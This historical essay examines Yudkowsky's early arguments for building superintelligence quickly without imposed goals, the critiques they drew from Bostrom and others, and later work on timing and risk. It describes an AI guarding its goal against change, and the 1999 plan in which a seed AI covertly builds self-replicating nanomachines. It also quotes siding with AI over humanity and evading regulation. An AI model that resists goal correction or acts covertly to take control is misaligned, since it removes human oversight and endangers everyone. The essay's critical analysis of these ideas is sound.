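Yudkowsky also used the argument to advise programmers. If nobody knows the right goal, any goal that programmers impose on an AI is a guess, and he thought the AI would be safer without it. His "Prime Directive of Artificial Intelligence" was never to lie to an AI and never to try to control it "except with truthful logic".

Yudkowsky proposed an interim goal system instead, which lets the AI repeat his own reasoning. The AI starts without a goal. It reasons that some goal may be worth pursuing, that it does not yet know which, and that a more intelligent mind would be more likely to find out. It therefore tries to become more intelligent until it knows the real goal. Yudkowsky considered this a safety feature because if the AI's thinking goes wrong, the reasoning that supports the interim goal fails and the AI does nothing, while an AI with an imposed goal carries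 on even when it has stopped thinking rationally.

He also worried that an AI might reinterpret a goal imposed on it. An instruction to "serve humans" would be no protection if the AI came to count robots as humans, or extermination as service. He credited this point to Asimov and to the novelist Greg Egan. In Egan's *Quarantine*, a device in the characters' brains makes them absolutely loyal to an organisation, and they conclude that only they can decide what the organisation truly is. In *Re: AI Prime Directive*, Yudkowsky complained that stories about robots running amok made readers want more restraints, when he thought the restraints had driven the robots mad.

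The novelist Damien Broderick thought the directive silly. In September 1998 he asked how any "limited mortal" could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary or illogical. Yudkowsky later replied that he had never said the directive was easy or even achievable, only that programmers should never break it on purpose. He offered a plainer version, in which programmers would check all the reasoning about goals three times, make sure the AI knew it was fallible, and otherwise let it make up its own mind. By March 1999 he was drafting a list of precautions to give the AI as items of knowledge, including one that a human should look over any tampering with its goal system.

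His test for an imposed goal was whether the AI could have thought of it "using nothing but pure logic". In the same thread, he used this test to reject a proposal that the choices best for one's own long-term interest are those that harm others least. But his own system may fail the test too. An AI can use logic to conclude that some goal might be correct, but it is not obvious that logic can make the AI care about acting on the correct goal, and a programmer who writes in that preference has imposed it. In February 1999 he insisted in *Re: Posthuman mind control* that he could write an AI without initial goals even if morality were subjective, and that simplicity favoured leaving them out. Bostrom replied that an intelligent agent has to know what it is trying to achieve. He imagined a cold, shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still has the goal of defeating the enemy.

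The safety feature also has a flaw. Yudkowsky assumed that errors would invalidate the interim goal, but bad reasoning often ends in a confident conclusion. An AI that had wrongly convinced itself that it had found the meaning of life would act on that belief rather than stop, and the programmers would have given it no other restraint.

Yudkowsky's criticism of imposed goals has held up better than his alternative. When Bostrom suggested giving a superintelligence strong moral drives that valued human survival, Yudkowsky asked him to define "human". He warned that an overly rigid definition might keep people alive for trillions of years, "endlessly screaming", while forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. He gave about a 1 per cent chance that such constraints could lead to paradise where humanity would otherwise be exterminated.

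Bostrom (1998) thought the danger was slim and that designers could reduce it, for example with a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision. He expected a superintelligence to easily work out what people meant by their moral terms. He thought the designers' task was to choose a moral system that placed great value on human survival and give the AI a strong desire to follow it. When asked what would happen if the designers got it wrong, he admitted that humanity might be finished.

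Another list member agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could make artificial constraints last in a self-modifying system of such complexity. He took this as a reason not to build one, and preferred a powerful tool with no mind of its own. If people cannot reliably control such a mind, they may build it and leave it uncontrolled, as Yudkowsky recommended, or decide not to build it.

### Allegiance to the Singularity

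In his comment for the 1998 collection, Yudkowsky warned that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He did not know whether Singularities upgrade the species that create them or take their members apart for atoms. He said he would balance the two sides' interests as long as he could, but if it came down to "Us or Them", he wrote, "I'm with Them".

This was bravado, but it does follow from his premises. If a smarter mind is the better judge of what is good, and it judges that humans should go, then a person who wants what is good has to side with the mind. Yudkowsky accepted this explicitly. He wrote that if the new minds exterminated his readers, it would be for reasons so compelling that the readers, if upgraded, would "helpfully commit suicide". He had already told Twirlip in 1996 that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not, ethically speaking, care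 whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms, though he was confident then that they would not. By the time he wrote *Singularity Analysis*, he had realised that he had no idea what "ethical" meant when applied to a Power, and that the ultimate good might require the Powers to grind people up.

Yudkowsky was also confident that the new minds would think of any rational objection to their own existence. If the Singularity were evil, they would work this out and "shut up, ship out, shape up, or shut down". On this view, hardly any outcome could count as evidence that he was wrong. He could take human survival as a sign that the new minds had found humans valuable, and extinction as a sign that they had found a good reason to end them. His argument leaves out the possibility that a very intelligent mind might kill everyone for no good reason, because he had already ruled it out.

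Yudkowsky acknowledged that his reasoning "assumes that questions of morality are questions of truth". He also considered the possibility that morality is arbitrary and differs from one observer to another, that all desires are ends in themselves, and that people have to balance them when they conflict. From this "selfish" perspective, he admitted, "I could be suicidally wrong", though the mistake would have killed other people as well. He added that immortality and godhood might be worth the risk, but this argument appeals to the sort of desires he had just set aside. He still chose to treat morality as a question of truth, because in his decisions rational goals, even hypothetical ones, took precedence over arbitrary ones.

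Hughes said his allegiance was first to himself, then to the people he cared about most, and only then to the Singularity. He wanted higher intelligence to transform his ego, not delete it. Yudkowsky answered that what mattered was for the intelligence to exist, and that "after that, I've handed over the responsibility".

Bostrom wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans, whether or not this was strictly moral. Yudkowsky said this was as immoral as torturing children to death. Bostrom replied that even if favoring human survival were slightly immoral, people should do it because they want to survive, and nobody could ask them to deliberately engineer their own martyrdom. He also argued on Yudkowsky's terms that the universe has room for a few inefficient humans, so sparing them would take few resources. If human life later turned out to have great moral value, letting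 a selfish superintelligence destroy it would have been a catastrophe hundreds of times worse than Hitler's crimes. Sparing humans was therefore a sensible precaution for anyone uncertain about what is good. Yudkowsky said he was uncertain, so he should have found this argument hard to dismiss.

### Park benches and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's own contribution to the 1998 collection contains the most far-reaching objection, though he was writing about prediction and did not present it as a reply to Yudkowsky. He called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" against its goals and adopt worthier ones. He argued that this is at most a law of human psychology, and that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He thought his park-bench superintelligence was plausible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it.

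The example illustrates two claims. The first is that a superintelligence could have such a goal. Finding the best way to make benches requires physics, engineering and strategy, and a mind can excel at all of these without asking whether benches are worth making. The second is that it would keep the goal. If the bench-maker considers devoting itself to human happiness instead, it will judge that choice, like any other, by how many benches would result. A version of itself that cared about happiness would make fewer, so it has a reason to refuse the change and to guard against accidental ones. The more intelligent it is, the better it can protect its goal. This reverses Yudkowsky's stability argument, in which he expected intelligence to weaken arbitrary goals.

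Bostrom had allowed that fundamental values can change, as they may at puberty, but not by a rational decision. Yudkowsky looked for counterexamples in human life. In a message of March 1999, he asked whether someone raised with New Age beliefs who becomes an agnostic is making a rational choice. Bostrom replied that believing in the healing power of crystals is a mistake about facts, and that a believer with the right evidence would be rational to give it up. Yudkowsky suspected him of bending the facts to suit his theory. There is some danger of this, since a theorist can always say that whatever changed was not a fundamental value. Human minds are a poor test in any case, because few people could say what their fundamental values are.

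In 2012 Bostrom named the first claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By then his examples included minds that only want to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or maximise the number of paperclips. He had also dropped the reassuring proviso of 1998. He now argued that an AI with a simple goal like these would be easier to build than one with human values, so people might build something like the bench-maker without meaning to.

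Philosophers were arguing about whether reason alone can tell a mind what to want long before there were computers. David Hume held that reason can discover facts and the means to an end but cannot by itself make anyone want anything. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds all rational beings because they are rational. For a Kantian, a mind that covers inhabited cities with benches is reasoning badly, even if it is very good at engineering.

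If Kant is right, Yudkowsky's hope has some support, but the orthogonality thesis can still be true, because Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A Kantian may insist that the bench-maker is not fully rational, but it would still kill people. To rescue the 1996 argument, a Kantian would have to show that nobody can build a mind with the dangerous skills unless it also has the moral kind of reason.

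Some critics accuse the thesis's defenders of using "intelligence" in two senses. They say the case for an intelligence explosion depends on a mind that can do everything a human mind can, including examining its goals and giving them up. A bench-maker that cannot do this lacks fully general intelligence, and one that can may stop making benches. The objection has some force, but being able to examine a goal does not give a mind a reason to drop it. People usually criticise one of their values by appealing to another, as when someone leaves a career for the sake of their family. A mind that values only benches has no second value to appeal to. The objection is stronger against an AI with many conflicting goals, as one trained on human behaviour might have, because it is hard to say how such a mind would settle them.

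A more elaborate reply starts from the difficulty of writing human values into a program. Bostrom himself stresses that a word like "happiness" must ultimately be defined in terms of mathematical operations and addresses in a computer's memory. An AI with complicated goals would therefore have to work out what they are by looking for the most coherent interpretation of them. Some philosophers argue that this search for coherence would extend beyond the AI's own goals. In their view, the AI has to cooperate with its future versions, which may differ from it a good deal, and no sharp line separates those versions from other agents, so it would come to give weight to everyone's goals. The step from future versions to strangers is weak, because an AI's reason to help its successors fades as their goals diverge from its own.

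Others deny that intelligence and goals are separable. They expect that a superintelligence told to make paperclips would put off the task while it developed mining, manufacturing and space travel, and might never return to it. On this view, every mind ends up pursuing greater intelligence, which is close to Yudkowsky's interim goal. But a patient paperclip-maker would also begin with mining and space travel, because they lead to more paperclips. Its early behaviour would look the same on either theory, and people living on top of useful ore would be in the same danger.

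The thesis also concerns only which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a bench-maker. A critic can accept it and still expect real AIs to pick up decent values from the people who train them. This reply does not help the 1996 argument, because Yudkowsky wanted people to give a superintelligence no values at all and rely on its intelligence to supply them, a policy he later rejected. If some highly intelligent minds are indifferent to the good, intelligence alone cannot guarantee a good outcome, and anyone who expects one has to explain what else in the AI's design or training will produce it.

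## Two reasons for haste: daily deaths and the race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had two reasons for wanting superintelligence built quickly: people it might save are dying every day, and humanity might destroy itself with nanotechnology before building it. The moral argument gives no reason to hurry, since smarter minds could do what is right just as well fifty years later.

### The cost of a year's delay

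Version 1.2.5 of the essay lists things that Yudkowsky has had enough of, including torture chambers, old age and "a planetary death rate of 150,000 sentient beings per day". He may have added the figure after 1996. *The Plan to Singularity* uses the same number to describe the day a superintelligence takes charge, when the death rate "comes to a screeching halt".

The figure is about right. It comes to 54.75 million deaths a year, slightly more than demographers now estimate for the late 1990s. The world then had about six billion people, so roughly 0.9 per cent of them died each year.

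If a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths. Anyone who could prevent deaths from old age and chose to wait would need a good reason, even though people tend to take those deaths for granted. One good reason would be that hurrying makes the superintelligence more likely to kill everyone. By 1998, Yudkowsky no longer ruled this out.

The death rate can be used to calculate how much a delay must lower the risk to be justified. The death of all six billion people would equal about 110 years of ordinary deaths, so a one-percentage-point chance of it means 60 million expected deaths, slightly more than a year's toll. Even someone who cares only about people now alive should accept a one-year delay if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points, and a ten-year delay if it lowers the risk by more than about nine. Whether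 waiting would lower the risk that much is a question about AI research that can't be answered from the death rate.

The appeal to daily deaths is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's moral argument, which assumes that no human knows what is ultimately good. If that is true, nobody can be sure that 55 million deaths a year are a reason to act.

### The steps of the plan

Yudkowsky thought of the plan before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he saw how to get from a new programming language to a seed AI. He had started from the seed AI and worked backwards. In chronological order, the steps were:

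1. Volunteers develop Flare, a programming language that makes it easy for programs to read and annotate other programs. Yudkowsky wanted to start here because Flare was easier to build and explain than an AI.
2. An open-source project develops Aicore, a general framework for AI. Programmers add a module for each subject, such as cash-flow analysis, and Aicore supplies the reasoning.
3. Companies adopt Aicore because it makes software cheaper to write and debug. The profits create an AI industry, which improves the framework faster than any single team could.
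4. A research project turns the mature framework into a seed AI called Elisson.
5. If its own computers are too slow, the project quietly rents a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars.
6. Elisson becomes superintelligent and designs nanotechnology, probably within days, using a small laboratory in the project's basement. The resulting machines copy themselves unnoticed until there are enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

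A nonprofit institute would pay for the early work and seek money from Silicon Valley millionaires. Yudkowsky guessed it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He wanted it to publish its accounts, including everyone's salary. He was "extremely reluctant" to run it himself because he saw his job as building the AI.

Yudkowsky hoped for a first version of Flare within a year and an AI that did something impressive within two or three. He did not expect many users for at least four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years for everything else before 2010, which was his estimate of the deadline for beating "other, more destructive technologies", not the date he thought most likely.

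Yudkowsky expected many people to hate the idea. He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and "evade those regulations if they are successful". He also wanted them to keep copies of their work in several countries, be ready to move to Australia or China, and prepare to work anonymously if a government banned the project. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States, and that legislators might hold back if they knew a ban would only send the work overseas. He had already dropped a plan to run the AI on computers across the Internet, mainly because it would attract public and government opposition.

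He would have liked the Singularity to happen without ever becoming a political issue. He thought articles for the general public could leave out the most alarming ideas, as long as they contained nothing he disbelieved and readers who later learned the rest would not feel deceived. But a few programmers would still have made an irreversible decision for six billion people, most of whom would have heard of it only afterwards. The main excuse for this was the emergency, and that excuse held only if the emergency was real.

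### Why nanotechnology set the deadline

In an appendix on "navigation", his name for the skill of choosing between possible futures, Yudkowsky explained how he had arrived at the dates. The basic method is to multiply the probability of each future by its value and add up the results:

value of an action = Σ P(future, given the action) × V(future)

He gave an example of a choice between two actions but did not work it out. The first action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. The second has a 20 per cent chance of leading to war and a 45 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. If the Singularity is worth 1, war is worth 0, and a future with neither is worth *v*, then the first action is worth 0.5 + 0.2*v* and the second is worth 0.45 + 0.35*v*. The second is therefore better if *v* is more than a third.

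The choice therefore depends on how good it would be for the world to go on without either event. Yudkowsky thought this could not last, and that life as we know it would end "when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". He had made a similar argument in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* in September 1998, writing that some generation would have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction and asking why anyone should put it off. One answer is that a later generation might be better prepared.

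To find the deadline, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He had at first given nanotechnology a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2012 and a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, but after recent breakthroughs and investments he moved the 50 per cent date to 2010 or earlier. That put AI about ten years behind nanotechnology and uploading about thirty. He thought extra money and programmers could close the ten-year gap but not the thirty-year one.

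In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, an August message to a list member called den Otter, Yudkowsky (1999) explained why he expected nanotechnology to be so deadly. He thought military machines that eat through matter would appear three months after the first working molecular assembler. Shields against accidental outbreaks would take a year, a working lunar colony two years and uploading four, and shields against the military version would never exist. If a private company made the breakthrough, he thought the American government would probably confiscate it. The government would then conquer the world or keep the technology secret, and if the secret got out, someone might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He expected either a dictatorship or a "nanowar".

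The plan also refers readers to "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that roughly equal powers would feel pressure to rearm before their rivals, and that once they had rearmed, whoever struck first would have an advantage. This is a reasonable worry, but the factories he had in mind would be "fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence", so getting AI first would not avoid that kind of arms race and might start it.

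Much of the case for hurrying rested on a forecast that nanotechnology would lead to chaos. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos" and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through.

Den Otter objected that a superintelligence would be a far worse weapon than nanotechnology, because it could keep inventing new ways to get past people's defences. Yudkowsky replied that it makes little difference whether something vaporises the Earth or toasts it to charcoal, and that an AI, unlike a nanomachine, "can have a conscience". The argument therefore depends again on whether intelligence makes a mind good, because if it does not, the plan replaces one possible cause of extinction with another.

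Yudkowsky worried that people might misuse AI, and wondered whether any technology capable of saving the world could also blow it up "two years earlier". He hoped that a seed AI would jump so quickly from below human intelligence to far above it that it would never be both dangerous and easy to control. Such a jump would make it harder for a general to use the AI as a weapon, but it would also give the programmers no time to notice a flaw in its goals.

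The last step of the plan also weakens the idea of a race between the two technologies. The AI would create advanced nanotechnology within days of becoming superintelligent, so the world would get both almost at once. Winning the race would mean the AI controlled nanotechnology before any government did.

Yudkowsky had a fallback in case nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence. People could design survival stations in advance and launch them into space before military nanotechnology existed. They could also prepare a cruder seed AI to run on the vastly faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. In such a crisis, he wrote, preserving the species had to come before saving individuals, including himself. But if the species comes first, 150,000 deaths a day are a weak reason to take even a small extra risk of extinction.

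### What happened by 2005 and 2010

Both target years passed without a seed AI or a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky got his institute, but no industry grew up around Flare or Aicore. The institute's stated aim had also changed by 2010. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes that aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

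Yudkowsky's forecast for nanotechnology was much less accurate than his forecast for AI. He was 95 per cent sure that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but nobody has yet built the general-purpose assembler that Drexler described. No AI could take over AI research in 2020 either, though the field was moving quickly by then and has moved much faster since. He feared that nanotechnology would arrive before superintelligence, but so far it has not, and he did not have to do anything to prevent it.

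He was partly right about how AI would spread. He expected it to first make money by helping programmers, and thought people might eventually write most ordinary software by telling an AI in plain language what they wanted. But he was wrong about how to build it. He insisted that a mind needed a huge amount of brilliant, original code, and that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would not be enough. The AI systems programmers now use come from fairly simple learning methods, enormous quantities of text and very expensive hardware. Companies with billions of dollars train the leading ones, so a nonprofit with two programmers would have had little chance.

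The missed dates show what can go wrong with an emergency deadline, though they do not prove that a nanotechnology race was impossible. Because of the deadline, Yudkowsky wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". If the plan had worked, his team would have launched a superintelligence by 2010 without being picky about what kind, to escape a danger that had still not appeared more than fifteen years later.

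### Joy's relinquishment and the replies to it

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shared much of Yudkowsky's fear but drew the opposite conclusion. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 article in *Wired*, he warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines. Their products might be able to copy themselves, and small groups might be able to use these technologies for mass destruction with little more than knowledge, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities.

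Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 and an international treaty banned in 1972. He wanted inspections to verify any new bans, and he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct similar to the Hippocratic oath.

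His precedent also shows how relinquishment can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, so Joy could reply that it did not test relinquishment with the verification he was asking for. But inspecting laboratories and computers worldwide would be far more intrusive than counting missiles.

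Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, argued that giving up whole fields would deprive people of cures, require something like a totalitarian state, and leave the work to the least responsible researchers. He preferred giving up only narrow applications, such as machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Max More made a similar case in "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future". John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, objected to the forecasts. They thought Joy had projected the technology's progress but left out society's reaction, though public resistance had already slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food.

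Their point also counts against Yudkowsky's deadline, and it gives Joy some support because it shows that societies can slow a technology that looks inevitable. Yudkowsky thought that societies would only do damage by trying. One of his rules was to assume that, in any large group, at least one person will do the thing you are worried about. In the exchange with den Otter, he said that he would do nothing to stop nanotechnology, because he could stop only the people he could influence, and they were "probably the best of all evils".

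This is a good argument against careful researchers quitting on their own, but it is weaker against a ban that binds everyone. A ban that someone eventually breaks may still delay the technology by twenty years, and Joy could have counted that as a success if people used the time well. How well a ban works depends heavily on whether the work needs equipment that inspectors can find. Bans also work better when only a few laboratories could do the work and none has much to gain from it. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* argued that nobody should create "mirror bacteria", made from mirror images of life's usual molecules, because immune systems might not recognise them. Some of them had been working towards such organisms. AI developers would have to give up far larger profits.

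### Changing the order of technologies

Bostrom proposed a middle course in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about dangers that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential. He doubted people could stop a valuable technology forever, but thought they could influence which technologies came first. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before engineered diseases, and defences against nanotechnological weapons should come before many countries can build the weapons.

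Bostrom made a more careful version of Yudkowsky's race argument in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003). He argued that people will probably have to risk building superintelligence at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect them from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive both, because it could not protect them from superintelligence. He concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

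Suppose that nanotechnology has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone and superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both, and their chance falls to 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent.

But these figures rest on the assumption that coming first does not make superintelligence more dangerous. Suppose a rushed project has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a patient one 20 per cent. People then have a 50 per cent chance of surviving if the rushed superintelligence comes first, but 56 per cent if nanotechnology comes first and the patient project follows, so the added risk from rushing outweighs the benefit of the better order. Acting "with great care" can conflict with acting "as soon as possible", and Bostrom's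 argument about order does not establish how much of one to give up for the other.

Slowing nanotechnology would have eased the conflict by giving both kinds of researcher more time. Yudkowsky had mostly ruled this out because he expected suppression to backfire. Nanotechnology ended up developing slowly even though no one suppressed it.

### One percentage point and ten million years

Bostrom compared delay with risk directly in "Astronomical Waste", also from 2003. He first made the losses from delay look far greater than Yudkowsky had. The galaxies nearest to ours contain roughly ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people living for a century, there could be 10²³ lives per century, or about 30 trillion per second. Each second of delay in settling those stars therefore loses several thousand times as many potential lives as there are people alive today. If the settlers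 were minds running on computers, the number would be far larger.

This sounds like the best possible argument for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Stars will provide usable energy for billions of years. If the future could last one billion years, a year's delay costs about a billionth of it, while extinction costs all of it. One percentage point of extinction risk is therefore worth 1 per cent of a billion years:

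0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The exact number hardly matters, because for such a person even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any delay people might realistically choose.

The result depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Many philosophers deny that failing to create a happy person harms anyone, or think it matters much less than an existing person's death. Bostrom noted that someone who counts only existing people has much more reason to want life-extending technology soon, since most of them will otherwise die before it arrives. For that person, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 13 months, at the death rates of the late 1990s, rather than ten million years.

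### The best time to launch

Bostrom returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), this time counting only people now alive. He was responding partly to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had roughly switched positions since 1998, when Bostrom was telling Yudkowsky to wait if waiting would save lives. Bostrom pointed out that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. He put the toll at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, and compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

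His simplest model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence now or never. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. These limits are high because the only alternative in the model is certain death within a normal lifetime.

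Most people who want to slow AI down are not proposing to wait forever, so Bostrom also asked how long it is worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. A short version of the calculation shows what drives the answer. Let *h* be the yearly chance of losing the benefit while waiting, and *p* the chance that a launch kills everyone. The chance of a good outcome after *t* years is then:

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*)

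Waiting is worthwhile as long as *p* falls by more than *h*(1 − *p*) a year. Binder (2021) used essentially the same rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If *p* starts at 50 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when *p* has fallen to *h*/(*h* + 0.1).

| What could go wrong while waiting | Yearly chance *h* | Launch when *p* reaches | Years of waiting |
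|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes, if very unlikely | 0.1% | 1% | 39 |
| An existing person dies, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 7% | 20 |
| An existing person dies, if 40 years is the average at a constant rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 |
| A nanotechnology race that could kill everyone | 10% | 50% | 0 |

The first and last rows use invented risks. The first row is close to the position in "Astronomical Waste", where the only important reason not to wait is that something else may end humanity in the meantime. The last row is Yudkowsky's position in 1999. His conclusion follows if the outside danger is great enough, but by the same calculation it is better to wait decades if the danger is small.

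The middle rows show that the result is sensitive to the assumed death rate, even for someone who counts only existing people. If people have an average of 40 more years to live and the death rate is constant, 2.5 per cent of them die each year. The real figure is about 0.75 per cent because most people are not yet old. It will rise as they age, so the best wait would be somewhere between the waits that these two rates give. Assuming a constant death rate therefore overstates how many people would die during a short pause.

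Bostrom found that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. A long wait makes little sense when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces it. The best delay is generally longer for people who care less about the distant future, because they place less value on centuries of extra life. Under the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", he suggested developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use.

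These results support speed much less strongly than the 97 per cent figure suggests. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. He also accepted that ordinary medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, which could make it worth waiting as long as 50 years. Critics complained that he did not estimate how likely this was. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

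The pause before full use may also be the hardest part to carry out. Shulman (2011) warned that a lead in AI could bring an overwhelming military advantage, giving states a reason to pursue even very dangerous research. Yudkowsky had the same fear about nanotechnology, but with AI, hurrying adds to the danger because each country's progress gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Personal interests could add to the pressure. Binder found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity. A head of state with ten years left to live has much more to gain from an early launch than a child does, and far more influence over its timing.

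## How the futurist forums received the case for speed

Few of the Extropians publicly agreed with Yudkowsky that everyone should hurry to build a smarter mind, though they already knew about the Singularity. Seven months before he announced his essay, *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) had compared several ways it might come about. Yudkowsky, a newcomer, irritated people by being so certain and taking up so much of the list's attention.

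### The "Singularity-worship" thread of 1996

In late November 1996, Yudkowsky suggested that the Extropians write a form letter to introduce "the untutored" to the Singularity. He argued, in a passage Hal Finney quoted on 30 November, that this one idea would spread faster than Extropian culture as a whole because it was smaller and easier to remember.

On 2 December Anders Sandberg wrote, "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!", using the list's word for an idea that spreads from person to person. He complained that many Extropians saw the Singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself", when it had no better support than the Marxist prediction of a dictatorship of the proletariat. He asked to see any well-researched paper on it. He called the outburst his "bi-monthly reaction", so the enthusiasm that annoyed him was probably older than the essay.

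In *Singularity-worship*, Forste (1996) quoted Sandberg's complaint and agreed with it. Forste was distressed that "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list, and he wanted to talk about free software instead. (In the Rapture, some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven.) Forste pointed out that members did not agree on what the Singularity was, when it would happen or whether it would be good.

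Yudkowsky replied that evening in *Re: Singularity-worship*. One of the passages he answered began "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity" and said that a good posthuman future would take critical thinking and hard work. Another warned that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". The charge of passivity baffled him because he wanted people to create smarter minds as soon as possible and leave everything else to them. He asked, "how do we get from there to inactivity?"

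His answer depended on sorting problems into two groups. Intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology and AI were "pre-Singularity" problems, and people should work on them. He put enhancement first because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI, a view he had reversed by 1999. The "post-Singularity" problems included how to revive frozen bodies, which mattered a good deal to a list where many people planned to be frozen, and whether the Singularity was a good thing. He thought "Almost certainly" was a good enough answer to the second question for the time being, but if the true answer was no, people would find out too late to do anything about it.

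He answered the charge of faith by saying that his views came from experience. He had learned from reading Hofstadter what it was like to face a mind he could never match, and from designing software what it was like to be the more capable one. He could see why the result looked "like religious ecstasy" to people who, he assumed, had never met anyone smarter than themselves. He added that "if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong". This was a poor defence, because appealing to experience that other people cannot check was one of the things that made him sound religious.

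The next day, Twirlip asked Yudkowsky how he could be sure that his experience extrapolated. Twirlip was almost certainly Damien Sullivan, who used the same email address in 1998. He took his example from Hofstadter's book, in which BlooP is an imaginary programming language where every loop must have a limit set in advance. FlooP drops that rule and can compute things that BlooP cannot. GlooP would be as far above FlooP as FlooP is above BlooP, but most computer scientists think no such language is possible. Twirlip compared Yudkowsky to BlooP admiring FlooP, since the gap Yudkowsky had noticed might be real even if there was no further gap above it.

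Yudkowsky's second answer, on 3 December, was better. He admitted that his statements had sounded like pure faith, and said that nobody could have known how much thinking about goals lay behind a line like "The Powers will be ethical". He then set out his reasoning so that people could look for mistakes in it, and asked Twirlip whether it was "now sufficiently atheist for you". But at the end of the month Hara Ra quoted a later version of the argument and remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned it into theology.

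Other members argued about how the idea affected people who believed it. Peter McCluskey found it one of the most powerful motivators possible, because the more sudden the change was, the easier it was to imagine one person making the difference between a future of friendly beings and one of hostile beings. Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people would react the other way, because so much responsibility would frighten them. McCluskey had also admitted that the idea made him more complacent about research into freezing bodies. Eugene Leitl replied, "The harm's done, already," and asked who would have developed a decent procedure by the time McCluskey was dying.

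The tone was often rough. When one member called Yudkowsky "an arrogant bastard", he answered that what counted on the list was the number of new ideas in a post, and that his critic's had none. He meant to go back to work and mostly stop posting, but was soon writing long messages again.

### The discussion of 1998

Robin Hanson tried to organise a more orderly discussion. On 17 August 1998, he told the list that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Vinge would reply, and then anyone could join an open debate on the list, which ran for two weeks from 6 September.

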